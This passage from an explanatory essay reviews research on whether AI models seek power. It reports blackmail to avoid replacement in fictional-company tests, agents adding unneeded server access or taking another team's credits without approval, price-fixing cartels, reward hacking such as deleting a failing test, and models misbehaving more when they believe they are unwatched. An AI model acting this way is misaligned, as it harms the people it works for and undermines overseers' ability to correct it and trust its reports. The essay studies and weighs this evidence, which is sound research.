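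Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add this as a fifth story, but doubt that they have missed much else. If it had a 20% chance of working, it would reduce a risk of 6.25% to 5%. They also caution against relying on it, because the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, a few misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity despite the rest, and safety might have made the aligned AIs less capable than the others.

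Carlsmith's method has the opposite weakness, since it underestimates the risk if it overlooks a way for things to go wrong. Dung therefore suggests using arguments for doom to set a lower bound and survival stories to set an upper one. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. It would be inconsistent to accept both Carlsmith's 5% and the strong optimist's 0.01% if they referred to the same kind of catastrophe, but they refer to slightly different kinds. Carlsmith counts any permanent disempowerment of humanity that ruins its future, while Cappelen and colleagues leave out worlds where people have lost political control but still run their own lives.

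## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Forecasts of catastrophe rely on guesses about what goals AI systems will have and how they will pursue them. Researchers can test some of those guesses now by giving an AI model a task and a chance to gain power or break the rules.

Only some results would be evidence. If researchers tell a model to gain as much power as possible and it does, they learn only that it can. It would be stronger evidence if a model with an ordinary task, such as tidying up a server, gave itself lasting control of the machine without anyone suggesting it. Even then, the model might not have hurt anybody. To find out whether a model would act against people, researchers also have to leave it a harmless way to reach its goal. Otherwise they learn only whether it would rather do harm than fail.

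### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic placed 16 leading models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that the company was about to replace it and that an employee involved in the replacement was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the employee in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another, deliberately extreme scenario, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

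The technology site VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models in Anthropic's tests when the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and the company intended to replace the model. Few real jobs combine both pressures with a secret the model could use for blackmail, and Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

Critics called the scenarios entrapment, because they gave the models a means of doing harm and few other ways to protect their goals. In Carlsmith's comparison, the best peaceful option offered the model almost nothing and blackmail looked likely to work, so only the model's inhibitions could hold it back. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often AIs would choose harm over a good alternative, but better evidence that the inhibitions of models in 2025 were weak.

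Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Anthropic also found that training a model on prompts very similar to the test's could greatly reduce blackmail without improving the model's behaviour in a separate assessment. A perfect score may therefore mean only that a model has learned to handle this kind of scenario, although Anthropic says other behaviour has improved too.

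*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, mislabelling, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. These are failures of alignment, but helping with a fraud or advising a whistleblower doesn't obviously give an AI any power.

Anthropic's safety reports are fairly reassuring. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found no new worrying tendencies in that model and repeated the company's judgement that the more capable Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than its predecessor, and that more capable recent Claude models were even better aligned. If greater intelligence by itself made models more dangerous, we would expect the opposite. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own models, and it puts a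 lot of work into aligning the strongest ones.

### Extra access on a server

A more direct test of power-seeking gives a model ordinary work and an opportunity to take more control than it needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. One task was to set up secure remote login, during which a model could also add its own key to keep access to the machine for later. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, and repeated runs under four sets of conditions produced 2,800 completed tasks.

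An AI judge flagged 51 of these for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. After this correction, the rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion, because it started on a list of future tasks before anyone asked it to. When Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain extra privileges and keep going after orders to stop, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates don't mean that it was missing obvious cases.

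In half of the conditions, the model also read that its operators would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Instrumental convergence suggests that this threat should encourage power-seeking. The judge flagged 2% of tasks with no threat or added oversight, 1% with only the threat, and about 2% with both. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded to the threat by doing more of its job. It went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and openly said that it was trying to avoid termination.

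These results favour the view that an AI with a good legitimate option will usually take it. But the tasks lasted at most 25 turns, and Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too little time for convergent behaviour to emerge. The rate was higher in tasks that took longer, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns compared with 1.0% for those that took five or fewer.

### When the honest route is blocked

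Dung, who argued that a capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity, has since helped to test how present models behave in lower-stakes situations. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale down some services and ask for an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

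Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also changed one feature of the tasks at a time to see what influenced the models.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
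| The rules are vague | 6.7% |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 17.6% |

Models hardly ever took a shortcut that didn't help, so usefulness seems to be part of the reason they took shortcuts. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, as we would expect if an AI weighs a forbidden action against its best alternative. This comparison also explains why higher stakes made no difference, since making success more important raises the value of both routes when both lead to success.

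Models took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, even when the official route was blocked. In one such case, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and said that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a follow-up on the three most tempting tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did reminding them of the rules. At least for small misdeeds, people can sometimes improve an AI's peaceful option with very little effort.

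Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that models were planning strategically against their users. They also note that taking a useful shortcut in one task doesn't establish convergence across different final goals. An earlier benchmark, InstrumentalEval (2025), tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider it narrow. Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that several groups have seen models resist shutdown in adversarial tests, though ambiguous instructions seem to explain much of this resistance in at least one well-known case.

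### Trading, sharing and taking

Other researchers have put AI agents in simulated societies, where they can share resources or take them. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent produces uses some of its energy, and an agent that runs out stops operating. When the researchers made the setting cooperative instead of competitive, agents began donating energy to revive others, sometimes so much that they shut themselves down, which an agent that put its own survival first would not do.

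*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents could share resources fairly, give some to one another, or exploit a source in a way that harmed humans. Some models almost never chose exploitation, while others did so up to 36 times in a single simulation, even when resources were abundant. This is stronger evidence for the pessimistic view than the blackmail study, because the agents had a harmless alternative. But the humans were fictional, and a model may treat harm in a game less seriously than real harm.

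Some agents also stop seeking resources once they have enough. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found that agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down when they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Settling down is what we would expect from an agent with a narrow goal. Continued exploration needn't indicate a broad goal, since an agent can explore without accumulating resources.

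Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in repeated games where both could gain, although the results depended on the model and the instructions. This fits Barnett's expectation that AIs will see the benefits of trade. However, AIs may cooperate with each other at other people's expense. Andon Labs had already seen deception and what it called power-seeking from several Claude models running a simulated vending-machine business. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8, which had improved somewhat on earlier models. According to NeuronFeed, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control prices.

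These agents broke the rules even though they had a peaceful way to pursue their goal, since a business can make money without fixing prices. But they did so through trade, and the harm would be that customers were overcharged. The simulations are therefore evidence that AIs will not always obey the law, but they give little evidence that AIs will turn to violence.

Groups of AIs can also do damage without any of them seeking power. Bales worries that many systems with modest goals could together exhaust what people need. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups in an earlier set of experiments failed to preserve a shared renewable resource, and that better reasoning doesn't reliably make models cooperate.

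### Why cheating is not power-seeking

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios where they could get a good score without doing the task, a practice known as reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models also cheated in evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which did not prompt them to do so. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

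Cheating is usually a way to finish a particular task, whereas power is useful for many goals. In the *SysAdmin* experiment, GPT-5.2 struggled to set up a server and then deleted the test that would have shown its failure. This gave it no money, access or influence it could use later. Cheating and power-seeking also weren't correlated across models.

| Model in *SysAdmin* | Power-seeking, corrected | Gaming the tests, judged by AI alone |
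|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Cheating still matters here, because an AI that readily uses forbidden means has weaker inhibitions against seizing power if it ever gets the chance. Gray Swan's figures suggest that this readiness depends heavily on the model. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the usefulness of cheating can't by itself explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Skill may explain some of it, since a weaker model has more reason to cheat at a task it can't do, but training probably matters a great deal too.

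Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check. It wants the rate of cheating to be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated at 0.8% of its opportunities would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

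### Amodei's doubts about the theory

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes another way cheating could lead to worse behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began misbehaving in other ways. The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was welcome, because it would help them understand the environments. This explanation doesn't depend on power being useful to the model. If it is right, a model's view of its own character can affect its behaviour as much as its goals do.

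Examples like this make Amodei sceptical of predicting AI behaviour from first principles. He considers the argument that a model trained on thousands of tasks learns that gaining power helps with many of them, and so learns to seek power everywhere. Amodei calls this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. It assumes that an AI pursues one coherent goal by whatever means work best, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models learn many humanlike personalities from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these personalities, and can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks.

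Amodei denies that misalignment is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but thinks it has "a measurable probability". He accepts what he considers a more moderate case for danger, in which training produces many strange behaviours, and some of these will be persistent and destructive and could threaten humanity once models are powerful enough. An AI might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, or decide that people deserve extinction for how they treat animals. It might also be power-hungry by temperament, instead of seeking power as a means to something else. On this view, refuting the inference from instrumental convergence to catastrophe would remove only one reason for concern.

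He also doubts that AIs would keep one another in check, because companies use similar training methods that might all fail in the same way. This weakens the hope Dung raised that many misaligned AIs would prevent one another from taking over.

Amodei answers the charge of entrapment by arguing that real training might accidentally contain similar traps, which developers might recognise only afterwards. This is a fair defence of experiments on training. As one critic pointed out, it is less convincing for the blackmail study, because that study tested finished models for dangers they might pose at work. The study's relevance therefore depends heavily on whether real workplaces resemble its scenarios. Amodei also worries that models may behave well because they detect that they are being tested. When researchers altered one model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated,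 it became more misaligned.

### Are present systems too weak to test the thesis?

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't engage with the actual arguments and considers only modest gains in capability. Another critic argues that instrumental convergence already describes markets, games and computer security well. This critic thinks the thesis predicts little about present models, and that this is connected to those models not being very dangerous. The critic argues that an AI powerful enough to do what people most want would seek power in some form, and that if a developer built one that didn't, somebody else could build a stronger one that did.

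A defender of Amodei's position replied with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would make its software slightly more likely to get written, and still not be persuaded to try, because training had shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the code exists. People often respond to clever arguments in the same way. The defender accepted that reckless developers might build something more dangerous, but considered this a different argument from the one Amodei was criticising.

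Future training might also change how models think. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models became good at reasoning mainly by imitating people, and so do not act like maximisers. Newer methods reward models for reaching correct answers, much as earlier programs learned to win at chess with strategies no human had taught them. The more training relies on such methods, the less we can infer about future models from ones that mostly imitate people.

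Present AI systems are weak only in some respects. Amodei reports that some of the strongest engineers he knows leave almost all their coding to AI. But *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions, concludes that agents still seem far from being able to keep an unauthorised copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. As long as a takeover would be sure to fail, a harmless AI and one waiting for a better opportunity might both behave perfectly, so we can't tell from good behaviour which one we have.

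This reply is right about takeover, but the experiments are still useful. If an agent can take another team's computing credits, we can test whether it will. Small thefts, cartels and unnecessary access to a server are also forms of power-seeking, or at least show a readiness to break rules. A patient AI might avoid them to escape notice, but it would have to recognise every such opportunity as a possible test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of test awareness in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, though a model could notice a test without mentioning it.

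### What would change people's minds?

People who expect peaceful coexistence would have more reason to worry if models with very different harmless goals began collecting the same kinds of power unprompted, when honest means would have been enough. It would be worse if the models did this more often as they became more capable, or if they hid it. Amodei says stronger rules would need better evidence of concrete and imminent danger than existed when he wrote, and he hopes laws requiring companies to publish their findings will reveal such evidence.

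Pessimists would need to see restraint in systems that had a real chance of getting away with something valuable and didn't suspect a test. Azarm and colleagues suggest experiments that last days or weeks, so that an agent has time to build up control. Researchers could also examine models' internal workings for plans that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Good conduct alone provides reassurance slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which rules out a true rate above about 1.8% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, in situations similar to the ones that matter.

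Some pessimists who think that strong AI must seek power also argue that building one that doesn't would not change their conclusion, because a more ruthless system could still outcompete it. Testing this claim would require a long competition between AIs that refuse to cheat, steal or collude and AIs that are willing to. If the honest AIs regularly did as well, or if people could reliably exclude the others, these pessimists would have much less reason to expect the ruthless ones to prevail.
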